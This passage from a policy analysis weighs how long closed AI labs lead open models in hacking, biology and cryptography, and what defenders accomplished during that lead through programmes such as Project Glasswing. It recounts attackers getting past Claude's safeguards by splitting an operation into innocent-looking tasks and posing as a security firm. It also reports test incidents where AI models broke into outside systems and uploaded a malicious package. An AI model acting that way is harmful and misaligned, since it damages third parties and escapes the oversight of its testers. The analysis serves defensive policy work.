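The evidence on biology is much thinner. OpenAI rates a model's biological risk as "High" if the model gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. In July 2025 it began treating its closed ChatGPT Agent as High. A month later it judged that its open model, gpt-oss, did not reach that level even after retraining. By OpenAI's assessment, the threshold then fell between its closed and open models.

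Open models have improved a great deal since. In a review of trends up to 2025, AISI found that the best models outperformed PhD-level experts at writing laboratory protocols and solving problems in the laboratory. It cited estimates that open models were generally four to eight months behind closed ones. If the lag was the same in biology, open models would have passed those milestones during 2026.

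CAISI found in July 2026 that GLM-5.2 performed similarly to the closed models in general science. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard questions in biology, chemistry and physics, it scored 91.4 percent, against 92.9 for Mythos Preview and 90.9 for Claude Opus 4.8. The gap was wider on a test of olympiad problems, where GLM-5.2 scored 74.5 percent and Mythos Preview 83.0. GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive biological questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models did. But CAISI checked only whether the answers were compliant and detailed, not whether they were correct.

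None of this settles whether an open model can guide a novice through making a pathogen. The threshold for that ability may still lie between the best open model and the best closed one. If so, m could be far larger in biology than in hacking, where open models have already reached several of the known thresholds. A lead-only agreement on biology could then still provide a lot of protection.

### The jump of April 2026

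Even without a sharp threshold, some months of lead carry much more risk than others, because models' abilities grow unevenly. For example, their hacking skill improved by an unusually large amount in April 2026.

AISI measures a model's hacking ability by the length of the tasks it completes 80 percent of the time, where length is the time a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it revised the estimate to 4.7 months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat both trends by a wide margin. Mythos Preview succeeded on every attempt at all six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more, so the test had become too easy to show its limit. AISI could not tell whether the two models were a one-time jump or the start of a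 faster trend.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index and fits a straight line to the scores of leading models since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that line, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

As a rough calculation, suppose open models were following the trend line four months late, so that before the jump the gap between closed and open models was worth four months of ordinary progress. When Mythos Preview arrived seven months early, the gap grew at once to 11 months of progress, although open developers were training at the same pace as before. An agreement in force that day would have covered nearly three times as much difference in ability as one in March. Companies that can delay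 only a few releases should therefore delay the ones that jump ahead of the trend.

Epoch AI separates exploiting a known flaw from finding one. Mythos Preview was far better than earlier models at exploiting flaws, but its advantage at finding them is less certain. The startup AISLE claims that even some small open models can recognize several of the flaws Anthropic used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. When Mythos Preview examined curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, it found one minor flaw, and the program's lead maintainer saw no sign that it did better than older tools. Organizations working with Anthropic reported a surge of newly found flaws that spring, but they had also begun spending much more on looking for them. So m was large for exploiting flaws but probably small, even in April, for finding them.

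#### A rival that was already public

The public got at least part of the jump in capability even though Anthropic held back Mythos Preview. By 30 April, about three weeks after Anthropic's announcement, Willison (2026) had noted that GPT-5.5 seemed comparable and was available to anyone. But some of the tests behind that view used an early version of Mythos Preview, or benchmarks on which both models scored near the top. Epoch AI found that the version Anthropic gave to defenders was much better at exploitation.

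On Epoch AI's index, Anthropic alone therefore held back about four months of progress, the difference between seven months ahead of trend and three. For skills where the two models were equal, Anthropic's restraint protected the public for three weeks at most. An agreement that included OpenAI could have covered the rest of the jump.

Epoch AI notes that skeptics also point out that the general release of GPT-5.5 did not lead to a catastrophe. This is some evidence that a guarded release at that level of ability has a low m. It is weaker evidence about Mythos Preview, which was better at the most dangerous part of the work. The evidence also covers only a few weeks before Epoch AI's analysis in June.

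### What gets past a closed model's safeguards

When UK AISI and CAISI compared Kimi K3 with American closed models, they switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure those models' full capabilities. Comparisons like this exaggerate m, which includes only misuse that gets past a released model's safeguards.

Wallace and colleagues mention reports of attackers using hosted models to write phishing messages and attack code. Anthropic described the best-known case in November 2025 in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*. A group that Anthropic believes was sponsored by the Chinese state used Claude against about 30 organizations and broke into a few of them. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work. The attackers divided the operation into small tasks that looked innocent and told Claude it was working for a legitimate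 security company.

This kind of deception is hard to stop, because the same request can come from an honest user or a hostile one. Kapoor and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that using a closed model to look for flaws isn't necessarily misuse, so a monitor has to guess the user's purpose. Tse and colleagues add that customers who pay to retrain a hosted model can sometimes override its safeguards. But a closed developer can cut off an attack it discovers, and Anthropic banned the accounts it identified.

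The case suggests that even a well-resourced group can gain from using a closed model. The group chose Claude in 2025, when R1, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2 were free to download, so Claude presumably offered something worth the risk of detection. One case can't show how often such groups need a closed model, and companies can report only the misuse they catch. If they rarely do, m would be small, because few people would both need a closed model and be able to misuse it. Skilled attackers are the most likely to get past safeguards but can also do the most with an open model, while unskilled attackers would gain more from a closed model but are more likely to be stopped.

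A closed developer may find it hard to withhold only a model's hacking ability. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI thinks this ability increasingly emerges as a by-product of general progress in programming and working independently. A company can block many hacking requests, as Anthropic did when it released Fable 5, but if it doesn't trust those blocks, it has to hold back the programming ability as well, which makes each month of delay a greater loss to the public. Meanwhile, open developers who want only a better programming assistant will acquire much of the same hacking skill.

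### Risk inside the laboratory

Loss of control, unlike misuse, may not require anyone outside the company to have access to the model. Kapoor and colleagues set aside scenarios in which AI takes over, and Tse and colleagues leave out loss of control because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse than closed release does. These exclusions are reasonable when comparing two ways of releasing a model, but some of the danger from loss of control comes before any release.

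Automated AI research is the clearest example. The company that trains the best model also has the chips, code and staff to use it for building the next one, while a customer who uses the same model through an app has none of these. If AI research speeds up faster than people can check the results, that will probably happen first inside a leading laboratory. Keeping Mythos from the public did not limit Anthropic's own use of it.

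Release can still add to the danger, because a model with hidden faults can do more damage when millions of people connect it to their email, their money and their companies' software. But outside users may also discover those faults sooner. Delaying release could therefore raise or lower the risk of loss of control, whereas it would reduce misuse during the lead, at least to some extent.

In the summer of 2026, several companies' models did real damage that did not come from misuse by the public. Anthropic disclosed four incidents between 30 July and 9 September in which Claude models broke into outside systems during hacking tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity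 incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic judged the behavior misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment.

Other developers had similar accidents. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during a test, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had entered the systems of three companies.

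People set these tests up badly, and the models were trying to do what testers had asked, so the incidents are very different from AI escaping human control. But they show that a model can harm outsiders while its developer is still checking whether it is dangerous. An agreement to delay release would not have prevented the incidents, and it might lead to more of them if companies used the delay to run further hacking tests under the same conditions. Keeping test systems off the internet and watching what the models do would address the problem directly.

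For these risks, the lead over the best open model is also the wrong measure of how much time a pause gains. Misuse spreads when someone publishes weights, but a laboratory can lose control of a model it never publishes. If one company stops training because a model looks uncontrollable, the time it gains ends when any other developer, open or closed, trains a similar model, even one it doesn't plan to release.

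## What defenders can get done in the time

In April 2026, some defenders could use Claude Mythos Preview while open models were still catching up. This was defenders' first real chance to use a lead of a few months to build lasting protection.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic (2026) launched Project Glasswing on 7 April. Its named partners were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. About 50 organizations had access at the start. Many of them make software that others depend on, so one repair at Microsoft or Cisco can protect very many users.

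On 2 June Anthropic extended the program to about 150 more organizations in more than 15 countries. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), these included organizations in power, water and healthcare, sectors with few April partners. Each organization had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it got the model.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since launch |
|---|---|---|
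| 7 April | About 50 partners have Mythos Preview | 0 |
| By 30 April | GPT-5.5, with similar results in British tests, is on general release | 23 |
| 2 June | Anthropic adds about 150 organizations | 56 |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public | 63 |
| 25 August | Z.AI publishes the weights of GLM-5.3 | 140 |

The April partners therefore had 140 days before anyone could download a near equal, and the organizations added in June had at most 84.

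Fable 5 was the first Mythos-class model that the general public could use (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*), but Anthropic withheld much of its hacking ability. Separate AI systems, called classifiers, watch for misuse and send suspicious requests to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 (The Hacker News, 2026). Vetted users could get the full hacking ability through another model, Mythos 5. The government's June ban covered both models, so defenders lost some of their time too.

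#### What the partners found and fixed

By 22 May the partners had found more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity in their own software, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Cloudflare found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic did not say how many of the ten thousand the partners had fixed in total.

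It gave more detail about open-source software, which anyone can inspect and volunteers often maintain. Anthropic itself had used Mythos Preview to scan more than a thousand such projects.

| Stage reached by 22 May | Serious flaws in open-source software |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview reports a flaw and rates it as serious | 6,202 |
| Security experts have assessed the report | 1,752 |
| They agree that the flaw is real and serious | 1,094 |
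| Anthropic has told the maintainers | 530 |
| The maintainers have fixed it | 75 |

The 530 include some flaws that Anthropic reported without assessing first, at the maintainers' request. If the remaining reports are as reliable as those the experts checked, the scan had found nearly 3,900 serious flaws. Maintainers had fixed about 2 percent of them.

The security expert Bruce Schneier found this strange. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), he objected that almost none of the flaws had patches and that Anthropic withheld the details needed to check its data. He also rejected the claim that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws.

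Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number: many reports were recent, some developers fix flaws without announcing it, and maintainers had more reports than they could handle. The first two would mean that the true position was better than it looked. The third limits what a lead can achieve. The count also dates from day 45 of 140, so it cannot show how much maintainers had finished when GLM-5.3 arrived.

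### OpenAI's wider access

OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber program gives qualifying defenders different levels of access to its models, including GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version with enhanced security skills. Ee and Kraprayoon contrast the program with Anthropic's small group of partners. OpenAI prefers to reach many defenders, with safeguards that depend on the level of access, and calls this "controlled acceleration". It has also proposed extending the program to allied democracies.

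Some of the best evidence for wider access comes from Anthropic. In three weeks, business customers used its publicly available Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws through a product called Claude Security. Open-source maintainers, who received reports from a stronger model, had fixed 75 serious flaws. The numbers aren't directly comparable, because Anthropic did not say how serious the 2,100 were. The businesses were also repairing their own code, while volunteer maintainers have to fit the work around other duties. Still, the difference suggests that defenders with staff and a decent model can fix more flaws than overworked maintainers who receive reports from a better one.

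Wider access also requires safeguards that work against users the developer hasn't vetted. On 2 June Anthropic wrote that, to its knowledge, no developer had safeguards strong enough for the general release of a model with hacking skills like those of Mythos Preview. It also estimated that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers would probably need such skills for defense. Its 200 partners were no more than about 0.1 percent of that number.

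The two companies' approaches have since become more similar. Anthropic released Fable 5 with its classifiers and planned to approve more security professionals through its verification program. OpenAI became more cautious with its Astra model, which it said in September had reached a "critical" threshold for hacking. It planned to release the model broadly but at first limit the strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

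Ee and Kraprayoon argue that neither company has a concrete plan for turning access into working defenses where they are most needed. Finding out which program did more good would require the same count from both, such as the number of fixes for serious flaws installed per month.

### From a discovered flaw to a protected user

Before a flaw stops being a danger, someone has to find it, confirm it, and write, test and distribute a fix, and then users have to install the fix. AI has sped up finding flaws far more than the other steps. Several Glasswing partners told Anthropic they were finding flaws more than ten times as fast as before.

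Confirming a flaw still takes an expert. Anthropic or one of six outside firms had to reproduce each reported flaw, judge how serious it was and look for an existing fix. By 22 May they had assessed 28 percent of the serious open-source reports and found that about one in ten of those assessed were false.

Fixing a serious flaw took two weeks on average. This figure probably covers only flaws that maintainers had already fixed, in which case the average will rise as they finish the harder ones. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly so they could keep up.

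Defenders need time to test fixes because a bad update can do as much damage as an attack. In 2024 a faulty update from CrowdStrike disrupted airports around the world. Each organization that receives a fix also has to check that it works with its own systems.

By convention, the software industry publishes a flaw 90 days after its discovery, or about 45 days after a fix if that comes sooner. The delay gives users time to install the fix. But 90 days is almost as long as Raschka's 93-day estimate of the general lead. A flaw found after 27 May would still have been within its 90 days when Z.AI published the weights of GLM-5.3. This includes every flaw found with Mythos Preview by the organizations added in June. Software developers who met the usual deadline could therefore still have finished too late.

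The 45 days for installation also seem long, since GLM-5.3 can turn a published fix into an attack. On 1 December, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) told organizations to expose less of their systems to the internet and to install patches within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*. Two AI models had just solved AISI's hardest simulated attack, in which the testers had planted no flaws.

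#### How many fixes would fit

If maintainers made all 75 open-source fixes in the 45 days after the launch, they averaged 1.7 a day. As a rough estimate, at that pace they would have fixed about 230 of the 3,900, or 6 percent, by the time GLM-5.3 arrived on day 140. If they had worked ten times as fast after 22 May, they would have fixed about 1,660, or 43 percent.

Even that large improvement would leave more than half of the flaws unrepaired. The protection could be better than you would expect from the percentage if maintainers fixed the most dangerous flaws first. It could also be worse, because developers have written these fixes but users may not have installed them.

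More fixes also mean more work for the people who install them. That spring, a release from Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times the usual number of patches. NCSC's *Preparing for a ‘vulnerability patch wave’* urges organizations to get ready for updates that address decades of neglected technical problems.

### Hospitals, utilities and other slow adopters

Hospitals, water companies and port authorities often run old equipment that they can't easily switch off for an update. These "trailing-edge organizations", as Ee and Kraprayoon call them, have long spent too little on security and must compete with banks for the same specialists. Many have been left alone because there were too few skilled attackers to target them, but cheap AI attacks could change that quickly.

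WannaCry, a malicious program that spread around the world in 2017, showed how long such organizations can leave a known flaw open. Microsoft had issued a fix for most of the affected Windows systems that March. Two months later, WannaCry disrupted about a third of the health service trusts in England. That delay in installing an available fix was nearly as long as the head start of the hospitals and utilities that joined Glasswing in June.

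A hospital that receives a powerful model can't use it immediately, because its staff must first learn to supervise it and add it to their systems without disrupting patient care. Ee and Kraprayoon warn that training enough skilled people could take years, even if employers raise pay. Some equipment takes even longer to replace, because flawed hardware can stay in service for decades.

Suppliers can shorten the wait, because a cloud provider or a company that manages security for many hospitals can install one improvement for all its customers. Ee and Kraprayoon therefore suggest giving priority to such companies, and also to widely used devices at the edge of networks. They cite research by the security company Mandiant, which found that the four flaws attackers exploited most in 2024 were all in devices of this kind.

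Industry and government warnings suggest that defenders have much less time than training and replacement take. On 27 August, two days after GLM-5.3's weights came out, more than a hundred companies warned that organizations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, as Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reported. Their letter called this period "the defenders' window", according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026). In *Cyber chief*, the NCSC says it expects AI-powered attacks on critical British infrastructure within two years and blames years of "tech on the cheap" for leaving organizations exposed.

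### Weaknesses in cryptography

Much of the cryptography that protects the internet relies on mathematical problems too hard for an attacker to solve. If someone finds a weakness in the mathematics itself, every affected system has to switch to a different method, because a software patch can't repair it.

In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said that they faced this problem. They wrote that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography now in use. They had told the US government first and consulted it on what to disclose. They did not publish their methods, the names of the algorithms or the exact dates of discovery. They restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their strongest models.

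The companies saw no immediate threat to the public. The weaknesses do not affect the post-quantum standards, newer methods that the US standards agency chose to withstand quantum computers. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms in use. Constantin (2026), citing Axios, reports in *Labs told NSA they could plausibly break encryption with more compute* that the companies had told the National Security Agency (NSA) they could plausibly break encryption with more computing power.

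This is one of the closest examples so far of two leading closed developers holding back the same dangerous knowledge. In July, by contrast, Anthropic published two attacks that Mythos Preview helped find, one on a proposed signature scheme and one on a weakened version of a common cipher. Neither affected any system in use, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). Secrecy is more valuable when many people rely on the broken method, but rivals can learn from the announcement itself that there is something to find.

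#### Who can switch in time

Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to move their own systems to the newer standards over several years. They now intend to finish in the first half of 2027, and earlier for critical systems. Most official deadlines are much later.

| Who | Deadline | Time from 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and OpenAI | First half of 2027 | Up to 7 months |
| Google | 2029 | Up to 3 years |
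| Important US federal systems, for agreeing on secret keys | 31 December 2030 | 4 years |
| British organizations, for the most urgent steps | 1 January 2031 | 4 years |
| Important US federal systems, for digital signatures | 31 December 2031 | 5 years |

The two American federal dates, reported by The Hacker News (2026), come from *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (White House, 2026), an order that President Trump signed on 22 June. The order's stated reason for the change is the danger of future quantum computers, so its dates probably don't allow for an AI discovery. American national security systems follow a separate schedule. Their new equipment must use the newer methods from 1 January 2027, according to *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026), but equipment already in use can take longer.

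After the discovery, the NSA urged the operators of those systems to move faster. Eight large technology companies supported the American guidance in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), but the statement set no date. Britain called for urgent action and kept its deadline, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC Post-Quantum Cryptography Advice*. The head of the NCSC still recommended a measured approach for most users. Organizations first have to find out where they use the old methods, and some of their equipment can't be updated.

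The lead in this field is unknown, partly because the companies have not disclosed when they made the discovery. The longest general lead that researchers measured in 2026 was eight months. If an open model could repeat the discovery eight months after the announcement, Anthropic and OpenAI would have finished about a month earlier, but important federal systems could still have more than three years to go. If repeating it took a lot of computing power, everyone would have more time against small criminals, but would gain much less against a rich government.

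Switching also can't protect everything people have already sent, because an attacker can record encrypted messages today and read them once a way to break the encryption is available. For messages that must stay secret for decades, each month before the switch adds to what an attacker can later read.

Fear of quantum computers led defenders to start changing their cryptographic methods several years before this discovery, and the work would be further behind without that start. In July, Willison (2026) quoted the cryptographer Matthew Green, who thought there "could not be a better time" for AI to become good at breaking codes, because the change was already under way.

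### Biological defense

Biological defenses take longer to build, and the lead helps with fewer of them. Defenders can often fix a software flaw before anyone exploits it, but they can't finish a vaccine against a new pathogen until they know what the pathogen is. Most of the time needed to make the vaccine therefore comes after an outbreak begins, however long the lead was.

Covid-19 vaccine development is the fastest large example. Scientists published the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and regulators first authorized a vaccine tested in a large clinical trial that December, about 11 months later. The mumps vaccine, which had held the record, took about four years. Researchers could work so quickly because they had already spent years studying related viruses and mRNA vaccines. An international effort called the 100 Days Mission aims to have a vaccine ready for first use within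 100 days of identifying a new threat. Factories would still have to make it, and health services would have to distribute it.

Before an outbreak, defenders can use the time a lead gives them only for general preparations, such as the DNA screening and stockpiles that Toner proposed. Amodei's warning that a biological defense could take years is a broad judgment, not a forecast for a particular program.

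Some general estimates put open models four to eight months behind closed ones. If the gap is the same in biology, the lead would cover 7 to 13 percent of a five-year program. Screening DNA orders might fit in that time better than other defenses, because suppliers can add checks without waiting for a clinical trial. But a check protects little if attackers can order from a supplier that doesn't use it.

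### How much of the work fits into the lead

How much of the work defenders can finish in the time available differs greatly between fields. For cryptography and biology, the table compares periods of time, because the remaining tasks can't be counted the way software flaws can.

| Field | Time needed | Lead available | Share that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large companies' own software | Often weeks per flaw | 140 days for Glasswing's April partners | Many fixes, but no total is available |
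| Open-source software | 9 months for 3,900 serious flaws at ten times the early pace, over 6 years at the early pace | 140 days | 6 to 43 percent |
| Hospitals and utilities | Often months to install a fix, years to train staff | At most 84 days, and none for most of them | Mainly what suppliers can fix for them |
| Cryptography at Anthropic and OpenAI | Up to 7 months | Unknown, 2 to 8 months if general estimates apply | About 30 percent to all |
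| Cryptography in important federal systems | 4 to 5 years | Unknown, 2 to 8 months if general estimates apply | 3 to 16 percent |
| General biological preparations | Years | Unknown, 4 to 8 months if general estimates apply | 7 to 13 percent of a five-year program |

Defenders who do the most important work first can get more protection than these shares suggest. A government that switches its most sensitive systems in eight months is better protected than one that switches the same number at random.

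It is harder to establish how much of this progress Glasswing caused. Anthropic believes the program prompted many other organizations to check their own code with public models. Alarm over a model supposedly too dangerous to release may have contributed as much as the restriction itself. In that case, a clear warning and a general release with safeguards might have led to the same repairs, with more defenders taking part. But a general release would have let attackers who got past the safeguards look for the same flaws while maintainers were still sorting through their reports.

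Defenders outside Glasswing also had a strong model, GPT-5.5, from late April, which makes the comparison harder. A count of repaired flaws also doesn't measure how many attacks the repairs prevented, since attackers might never have found some of those flaws.

The next company to hold back a model could measure how much early access speeds up repairs by randomizing part of the order in which software projects get access. If it had room for only half of a group of equally important projects, it could choose that half at random and compare how quickly the two halves fixed their serious flaws. This would not show what would have happened if the model had been released publicly.
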